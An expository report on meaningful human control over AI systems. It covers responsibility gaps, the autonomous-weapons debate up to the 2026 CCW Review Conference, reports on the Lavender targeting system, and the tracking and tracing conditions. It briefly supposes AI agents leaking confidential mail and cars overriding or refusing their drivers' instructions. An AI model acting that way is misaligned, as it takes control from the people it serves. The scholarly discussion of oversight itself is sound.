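# Meaningful human control over AI, and the question of what to delegate first

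## Control, delegation and responsibility: the ideas needed

Meaningful human control (MHC) is enough control over a machine that people direct what it does and can answer for it. Campaigners first demanded it for autonomous weapons. Writers on ethics and law now also demand it for cars, medical software, hiring, welfare and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions without a person approving each one. They disagree about what MHC requires, and some critics think the question of what machines ought to produce comes first.

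Suppose software analyses the picture from a camera at the entrance of a railway station and sends short messages to a guard. When a man waits alone by the door for twenty minutes, one version of the system sends "standing alone by the door for twenty minutes", while another sends "suspicious". The ACLU (2019), an American civil-liberties organisation, described real software like the second version, "video analytics" that can alert the authorities when it detects something or someone deemed suspicious.

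The message is the system's output, meaning whatever a machine produces, whether a label, a score, a recommendation, a text or an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats outputs ranging from a restaurant tip to "bail is denied" and "target identified and engaged" as decisions. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, objects to that word, arguing that present systems are not agents and only execute processes. This report uses "output" to avoid that dispute.

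Delegation means having a machine produce an output that a person would otherwise produce. Before the station bought the software, the guard watched the screens and judged whether somebody needed attention. Now the software does that work and sends her a message, and she still chooses whether to walk over to the door. Delegation can cover a small part of a job or nearly all of it.

Two questions arise about the camera. One is how people can control it, including what the guard must know, whether she can overrule it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The other is whether its message should only describe the man or also include a judgement of him. We call this the prior question because people can ask it before they ask anything about control.

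### How a machine-learning system comes by its outputs

A programmer could write part of the first version by hand, as a rule that shows the message if a person stays within two metres of the door for twenty minutes with nobody else nearby. Anyone who can read the program can find that rule and change it. Early AI systems for medical diagnosis or for tracing engine faults relied entirely on long lists of explicit rules like this, which their makers could inspect and correct.

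Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognising a person in a grid of coloured dots, and a rule for "suspicious" would be harder still. Engineers use machine learning instead. They collect thousands of video clips and pay people to label them. These annotators have little say over the project, but as Kronman and Zingerle (2022), in *Suspicious Behavior*, point out, their labels help to shape how the finished system will interpret what people do. The engineers then fit a neural network to the labelled clips. A network consists of many small units, and each unit does a simple sum. With three incoming signals *i*₁, *i*₂ and *i*₃, it computes

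*output* = *f*(*w*₁*i*₁ + *w*₂*i*₂ + *w*₃*i*₃),

where the *w*s are numbers called weights and *f* is a fixed function. The result passes to the units in the next layer, and the last layer delivers, say, a score between 0 and 1 for "suspicious".

At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are worthless. Suppose the network gives 0.3 to a clip that the annotators marked as suspicious, so the right score was 1. For each weight, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the score closer to 1, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over all the clips many times until the scores mostly agree with the labels, without anyone writing down what makes a person suspicious.

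Matthias (2004) pointed out early, in *The responsibility gap*, that a trained network contains no list of what it has learned, only a large table of weights. Its makers can feed it test cases and watch the results, but they cannot read off what information it holds or lacks. They can even train it to draw distinctions that they could not state as a rule. The station's network may respond to the way a man shifts his weight, to his hood, or to the poor light in which most of the "suspicious" clips happened to be filmed, and the engineers may be unable to say which. Both versions of the camera have this problem, since the software that finds a person and a door in the picture is also a trained network.

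The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the opacity faced by a rejected credit-card applicant, who has no access to the system, from the opacity that remains even for expert programmers. Some philosophers suspect that part of the second kind can't be removed even in principle. Matthias's statement is too absolute today, because researchers in explainable AI now try to recover what drives a network's outputs. Their tools chiefly find causes. If a tool shows that the pixels around the hood raised the score, the guard learns what caused the higher score. This doesn't establish whether a hood is a good reason to question a man, and responsibility depends on reasons of that kind.

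### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in a machine's operation in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, computes an output and acts on it. Suppose the station connects its camera to the door lock. With a human in the loop, the software sends its message and the door stays open until the guard presses a button. With a human on the loop, the software locks the door itself, but the guard watches and can override it at any moment. With the human out of the loop (Wood, following military usage, writes "off the loop"), nobody can guide or override the system once it is running.

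These terms describe a person's position, not how much she controls. The guard who locks the door each time she reads "suspicious" is in the loop by definition, even if she controls very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. A person may be able to influence one part of the process, but not the part that matters morally. She may have too little information, or no real options, as when her whole task is to push a button whenever a light goes on. She may also misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to react well under the circumstances.

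Wood illustrates the opposite case with a thermostat. A man sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and forgets about it. The thermostat then switches the heating on and off all day without supervision, but the temperature is still his choice.

The vocabulary fits AI agents even less well. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each item, she gains nothing by delegating. But if she only checks for patterns occasionally, the agent may have sent a confidential remark to a journalist before she notices. Some recent authors have therefore added a position called human over the loop, in which a person sets the goals and limits before the system acts. In this example,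 she would decide in advance what the agent may send and which messages it must pass on to her.

### The responsibility gap

Causing a harm is different from being morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook, explains the difference with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. She stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, the tube breaks, and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but it would be wrong to punish her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, others could rightly blame and punish her.

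Philosophers usually explain such cases with two conditions for responsibility. The control condition requires that the person could shape what happened. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what might come of it. In Matthias's wording, a responsible agent knows the particular facts surrounding the action and can freely choose among a suitable set of alternatives. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light because she never learned the rule is still to blame, since drivers have a duty to learn it.

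With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets the conditions. Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by stating what the device will do in normal use, and that responsibility moves with it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. A vehicle on Mars might steer by its own records of what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, and fall into a hole. The operator on Earth would have given no command that led there, and the programmer could reply that the method was sound and that the fatal turn depended on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Similarly, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting for half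 an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation.

So nobody has enough control over these actions to take responsibility for them, which Matthias called the responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible under the usual rules. He also considered having an expert check every output. But one of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and nobody would need it if an expert were available to check each diagnosis.

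Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, pressed the point where it hurts most. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. By stipulation there was no fault in the targeting and no confusion in the orders. Sparrow goes through the candidates for a war-crimes trial:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. And the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they could predict or control what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
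- The commanding officer accepted a risk, much as an officer does who orders long-range artillery fire. But if the aircraft really selects its own targets, the officer did not control the selection, and punishment would be unfair.
- The machine itself is no candidate, because punishment makes sense only for a being that can suffer from it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be held responsible. He argues that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong. He granted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and the responsibility gap appears only as their autonomy grows.

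Keeping a human in the loop does not clearly close the responsibility gap. Sparrow expected the speed of combat to push human approval aside, but he also saw a problem where approval remains. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that the onboard software has wrongly marked as an enemy, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. The guard at the station is in a similar position when she removes a man because of one word on a screen.

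A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much responsibility each one bears. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, many had contributed, from the crewman who left the doors open to the ship's designers. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the idea of a gap to AI agents, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. As stated, that is at least partly a problem of many hands.

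Some philosophers, including Tigard (2021) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that machines open such gaps. The handbook chapter attacks the control condition with the case of a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control at the moment of the accident, but most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in a similar position, knowing that such weapons can kill civilians. Matthias and the chapter disagree about what people must foresee to be responsible. Matthias says they must foresee the particular event, and that a statistic about how often lifts fail is no help in assigning responsibility. For the chapter, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, though it concedes that a gap can remain where even that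 was unforeseeable. The driver's case makes this argument easier to accept because many would call her choice reckless. A clinic that uses the cancer program with a known and low rate of error, for patients who would otherwise get no diagnosis, has also taken a risk knowingly, but it is much harder to see the clinic as deserving punishment.

Others accept that there is a responsibility gap but worry less about it. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome one. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether AI really upsets the practice of assigning responsibility or only causes temporary confusion.

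Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues the reverse, that too many people are responsible. He begins with a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss this as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what he did, even if it is only that he took every care and failed. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and it applies to anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. It is weaker than blame, so it would not give Sparrow a defendant whom a court could justly convict, but it can apply to many people at once. If the station's guard wrongly turns the man away from the door, she, the managers who bought the software and the engineers who trained it may all owe him an answer, and his difficulty will be getting one from any of them.

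## How the debate on autonomous weapons produced the concept

Kiener asks who must answer for harm after a machine has caused it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to settle this in advance by requiring people to keep enough control over each attack that someone could answer for it. The British organisation Article 36 began pressing for "meaningful human control" in 2013. In the same year, autonomous weapons reached the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

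Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing for CCW diplomats while Moyes was running Article 36. They derive the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her, without clear awareness of what she is doing, does not have substantive control.

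The first premise reports an opinion without arguing for it. Together the two premises rule out the extremes and leave everything in between open, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge. They say the word "meaningful" mainly signals that somebody still has to work out what form of control is necessary. Diplomats and lawyers tried to do so before philosophers proposed the conditions of tracking and tracing.

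The phrase's vagueness probably helped it gain support. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that states with opposed positions could all endorse it, and that it let them avoid a dispute over definitions. The British defence ministry called a weapon autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon can do. The US Department of Defense counted any weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. That definition covers Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets fired at Israel; the Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that can circle for nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy; and arguably landmines. Diplomats can discuss how much control people need over a weapon without settling which definition to use.

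### What control over an attack consists of

Roff and Moyes list four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while her information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Identifiable people face consequences for what they did or failed to do.

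The elements depend on one another. A commander may know exactly how a weapon works and still be unable to predict what it will hit, because that also depends on who walks into the area. The wider the area and the longer the weapon operates there, the less she can predict from knowing how it works.

For this reason Roff and Moyes want human control over each attack separately. The Geneva Conventions' Additional Protocol I places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that a human must make a fresh legal judgement each time. In their view, a general's approval of a campaign does not meet this requirement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new order.

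But the law does not define how large an attack is. One attack can involve many shots at many targets, and an army could describe a week of strikes by a roaming drone as a single attack. Roff and Moyes recognize this danger and think a requirement of human control would keep the term from being stretched this way. It is hard to see how the requirement could do this alone, since they use the same term to define it.

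The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a shorter list of requirements in their 2015 paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to tell whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. Horowitz and Scharre were wary of setting a standard that ordinary weapons would fail, and observed that since the catapult, soldiers have fired at places they could not watch in real time. Their list therefore does not require that operators be able to stop the weapon once it is on its way, while Roff and Moyes want at least the potential for intervention.

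The US government avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level suits every weapon and situation. The change from "control" to "judgment" matters at least as much, because a commander can exercise judgment when she decides to launch a weapon and have no influence over it for the next nine hours.

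The American formula came with fairly strict rules. As the directive stood when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, it allowed weapons to choose targets unsupervised only when using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. But senior officials could waive these limits, and a later government could rewrite them. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as a reason for an international rule.

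### Three roles for the operator

Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles that people are supposed to play and a machine cannot. Each role rests on a different argument and requires something different of the operator.

The operator must act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians. Image-recognition systems make mistakes that no soldier would make. In tests, they have mistaken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, they could still fail disastrously in a case that a person would have got right. To catch such a failure, an operator needs her own view of the scene, enough time to study it and a working means of aborting the attack. But operators also overrule machines that are right, a limit to the argument that Amoroso and Tamburrini do not press. Whether a fail-safe saves lives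 on balance therefore depends on how well operators can tell when the machine is wrong.

A court must also be able to hold the operator responsible, which makes the operator what Amoroso and Tamburrini call an "accountability attractor". War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so the operator has to be able to foresee what the weapon will do. They borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen if she withheld the order. She can rely on this only if the battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. A Harpy's operator may know at launch that the only radars in the area are on uninhabited land. Some hours later the enemy may have moved one next to a hospital, and the operator could plausibly plead that she had no way of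 knowing. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay compensation would not fill this gap in responsibility, because paying for damage and condemning a crime serve different purposes.

Finally, the operator must make the decision to take a life. Amoroso and Tamburrini follow Sparrow, who thinks that killing a person, even an enemy soldier, is compatible with respect only if somebody has decided that this person should die. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, arguing that there is nothing disrespectful about an armed robot, just as there is nothing inconsiderate about a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think her comparison leaves out the difference between checking that a target is legitimate and weighing the value of a human life. On this view better software would not help, because even if a weapon never made a mistake, nobody would have decided that the target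 should die. This is the most contested of the three arguments. Artillery fired at a map reference kills soldiers without anyone deciding about each of them individually, and few people think it unlawful for that reason.

No single level of supervision secures all three roles for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. In their version, the two highest levels would apply by default, and states would have to agree on every exception.

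| Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By agreed exception, for example when planners have already chosen the targets, or against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
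| A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects such as incoming shells |
| A program selects and attacks alone, within goals people set at the start | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is really the operator's |

Armed forces have sometimes set similar limits themselves. The British Brimstone missile could search for targets inside a box that the operator marked on a map. This mode did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick out the target with a laser.

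### Ekelhof's objection: control is spread over the whole process

All these proposals concentrate on the person nearest the weapon. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, objected that armed forces do not work like that. In a planned air strike with an ordinary guided bomb, analysts find and study the building, lawyers review the case, planners choose the bomb and the hour, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot flies to the release point and drops a bomb that steers itself by satellite. She may never see the building. Judged only by what she knows, she resembles the person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, though nobody would call the strike uncontrolled. Ekelhof concluded that control is distributed across the targeting process, and that a rule about one operator and one weapon is focused on the wrong place.

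The Dutch government took a similar view in the UN talks, arguing that commanders can exercise meaningful control while they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for fixed targets that planners know about in advance, such as a building. But they object that a weapon searching for targets that turn up later, such as a mobile radar near a hospital, would have unlimited freedom after launch.

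Ekelhof's description of military practice is hard to dispute, and it makes the problem larger. If people exercise control mainly through the work they do before the pilot takes off, software that does that work can reduce human control even if no one builds an autonomous weapon.

### When software proposes the targets

Armies have been building such software for years. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (Schwarz, 2021) describes two American programmes. Project Maven, which began in 2017, analyses drone imagery to identify and track potential targets. ATLAS, a system for ground vehicles, was meant to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. An army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. ATLAS gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" and leaves them to decide which are hostile.

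Schwarz doubts that people can meaningfully control such systems at all. Most proposals treat a weapon as a tool that simply carries out its user's intentions, which is reasonable for a rifle. But software that controls what people see, and how fast they see it, also shapes what they think they have to decide. If the crew's screen shows six objects of interest, they decide which of the six to attack and don't consider anything the program passed over. The faster and more complex the processing, the more the crew depend on the interface to identify what matters. In Schwarz's view, this leaves them without the room they need for moral judgement.

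She argues largely from theories of technology and takes her examples from official plans and statements, which are better evidence of what the designers wanted than of how crews behave. Her argument may also apply too broadly, since paper maps and staff officers' summaries select what a commander sees too.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used a system called Lavender to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that in the first weeks of the war it labeled up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. A check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about one time in ten. The officers said the army permitted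 strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli army disputed this. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures.

If the figures are roughly right, one officer spending twenty seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the work would take about eighteen years. If the error rate held across the list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have caught only the women. An army could assign hundreds of analysts to review the names more carefully, but it would then give up much of the labour that the software had saved.

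Speed is a different problem, because adding analysts does not give a crew more than a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Such a short time is tolerable for Iron Dome, which targets rockets, but much less so when the target list contains people and the urgency comes from the army's own wish to strike faster.

Formally, the officers had plenty of control. They approved targets that a program had selected, or perhaps even chose among its suggestions, which is a level that Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale allows by default. Yet an officer with twenty seconds to decide can hardly act as a fail-safe. She does not know enough to be fairly blamed for a mistake, and the number of civilian deaths allowed has been set for a whole class of targets before she sees the name. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want systems that explain their suggestions and operators who understand the systems' limits.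 But an explanation takes time to read, so any rule that relies on one would also have to limit how many targets a person approves in a day.

### The Red Cross's proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are aimed at people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. States would require human supervision and the power to intervene for all other autonomous weapons, and would limit their targets, area and duration of use.

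The ban on weapons aimed at people settles what may be delegated before the question of control arises. No machine may attack a person on its own, however well somebody supervises it. The ban on unpredictable weapons is different because it excludes them on the grounds that nobody could control them.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives practical reasons for the first ban. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. These reasons depend partly on what machines can recognise, and might weaken if machines improved. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, used stronger language in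 a joint appeal in August 2026, calling "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*). This moral objection would apply even if a machine never mistook a surrendering soldier for a fighting one.

For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. A machine given the bus as a target in the morning might destroy it in the afternoon when it is full of civilians, whereas a tank would still be a military target. This rule, too, restricts what the machine may do, so the supervisor has fewer mistakes to catch.

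Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the ICRC's proposal permits whatever it does not prohibit. They would require close control of any weapon that states had not exempted. Neither proposal would have ruled out Lavender. As the officers described it, the system produced names and people ordered the strikes. It was therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the ban does not cover recommendations.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

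In 2023 the CCW's member states told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of December that year, joined the vocabularies of the two camps. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" would be needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. States should ensure it by five measures:

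- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human being assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can disable itself;
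- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This is much more concrete than Article 36's two premises, and several of the measures resemble what Roff and Moyes asked for. But negotiators had deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked them to restore it. By July 2026 the text included a similar requirement again, but it no longer restricted the weapons to military targets and still did not ban weapons aimed at people.

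The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that, because of the words "capable of", equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one in a network where any sensor can pass data to any weapon. The text's references to human control may create no new obligations. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it understood these references to set no legal standard beyond existing law and not to require constant direct control.

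The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still instructed the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

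The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

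## The two conditions: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The measures that diplomats discussed in Geneva apply to little besides weapons. A limit on the number of engagements, for example, is no use to a carmaker or a hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition of meaningful human control that would apply to any machine, and they looked for one in a much older debate about when people control their own actions.

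### From controlling oneself to controlling a machine

The two conditions build on the theory of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. They ask what process, or "mechanism", led to an action. The mechanism might be careful thought, habit or panic. A person is responsible for the action if the mechanism responds to reasons and is her own.

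Suppose an agoraphobic woman sees from her window that someone in the street needs help. She agrees that she ought to go out, and she would be in no danger, but her phobia keeps her indoors. It would do so even if the reason to go were much stronger, so she is not to blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the theory requires only moderate responsiveness, which means that the mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and lead the person to act on some of them in some circumstances. A neighbour who stays in because she is enjoying a film also ignores a good reason, but she is responsible for staying in because she would have gone out for a worse emergency.

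The second requirement, ownership, deals with people who respond well to reasons that somebody else has planted in them, for example by brainwashing. A person owns her mechanism if she has taken responsibility for it, which means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for the effects, and has proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew what kind of procedure she was relying on.

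Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits machines because it requires only that the mechanism behind a decision work in the right way. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a human power to escape the ordinary chain of causes, in which case it would disappear whenever a machine took over a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond one person's head, treating the machine, its users, its makers and the rules they follow as a single mechanism through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the condition of tracking, and ownership becomes the condition of tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

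### Tracking: what would have happened otherwise

To satisfy tracking, a system must be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is knowledge only if it would have been different had the fact been different. For example, a viewer sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won this year's title. He does win it. But unknown to the viewer, rain had interrupted play and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer had good grounds for a true belief but did not know that Federer had won, because the viewer would have believed it even if he had lost.

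The same test applies to a machine. Take a reason R that calls for the behaviour B, and keep everything else the same:

- If R held, the system would do B.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do B.

These are claims about what would happen in other situations, so good results so far cannot prove them. Researchers once trained a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. But it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

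A system has to track facts as well as reasons. A car that detects a child and keeps going fails the tracking condition, and so does a car that would stop for any child but classifies this one as a shadow. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require a care robot to be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

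### Near and distant reasons in a partly automated car

A driver is on the motorway when her car, which can steer and keep its distance by itself, steers right. Several reasons could explain this: she wants to take the exit, get home, have an early night, and do well at work tomorrow. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose proposal Veluwenkamp discusses, arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to turn right, are simple and close in time to the action. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more remote and usually more complex.

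A car can track a driver's proximal reasons but fail to track her distal ones. If she wanted to slow down, she would press the brake and the car would slow. The car tracks that proximal reason, as cars did long before they were automated. But if she falls asleep while the car is steering itself and a lorry has stopped ahead, she still has a distal reason, which is to get home alive. If the sensors miss the lorry, the car fails to track that reason because it drives on as it would on an empty road. In 2016, a driver died when a car in autonomous mode classified a white lorry as sky.

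Better automation could fix this failure. The car might detect the lorry, or pull over when it detects that the driver's eyes have closed. It would then do more by itself and also be under more human control. This is the account's most surprising consequence, since talk of people in, on and out of the loop suggests that control shrinks as automation grows.

When reasons conflict, a system needs a rule for which one to respond to. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer as an illustration. Under this rule, a car responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy has chosen to drive herself home. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over and avoids a collision.

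The tracking condition requires only that a system respond to human reasons. These may belong to the user, designers, lawmakers or others, so somebody has to decide whose reasons count. If a car takes the wheel from Lucy to avoid an obstruction, she might complain that it has reduced her control. One could reply that she wanted to arrive safely and had not noticed the obstruction, which is convincing as long as the car is acting on her own reasons. But a car might also refuse to break the speed limit for a man driving his injured daughter to hospital. That car meets the condition by tracking the legislators' reasons, even though it overrides his.

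### Tracking when nobody intervenes

A system can track reasons without anyone operating it, as Wood's thermostat does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more serious case, the collision avoidance systems that make airliners swerve when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots can override these systems, but the normal policy in a split-second emergency is to let them work. If no other aircraft were there, the plane would keep its course. So the system tracks the pilots' reason to avoid a collision, and does so faster than any pilot could.

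A system's surroundings can also help keep it under human control. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, may still be under control if it drives in a separate lane where it never encounters them.

For weapons, this supports the Dutch view that commanders can exercise control while planning an attack, provided they send the weapon only where it will behave as they have reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think the robots of 2018 could meet the condition on a changing battlefield. Such a weapon would have to distinguish civilians from combatants and from civilians who appear to have joined the fighting.

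Control also does not make an action right. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants and she knows what she is doing, so in their view she has meaningful human control over it and is guilty of the attack.

### The reasons people act on and the reasons they have

It is odd to say that this weapon tracks the relevant moral reasons, because morality counts against the attack. Veluwenkamp explains this partly by an ambiguity in the word "reason". Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. This belief and desire are her motivating reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, so if the day will stay dry, Alida has no normative reason to carry an umbrella. This distinction is separate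 from the one between proximal and distal reasons, because people can have motivating or normative reasons for a single turn of the wheel or for a whole career.

Several later writers on meaningful human control describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on normative reasons. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she craves the drug and believes, correctly, that it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. A machine that tracked only its user's motivating reasons would act on a craving as readily as on a sensible plan.

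Kozlovski replies that people sometimes want a machine to go along with their bad reasons. If a man tells his car to drive over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, it seems right for the car to refuse. But if a gambling addict tells it to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, many would hesitate to let the car refuse, although he has no good reason to go. Designers could set limits in advance, so that the car never drives on lawns except in emergencies and never evaluates a destination. Setting those limits would mean deciding which normative reasons the car should respond to.

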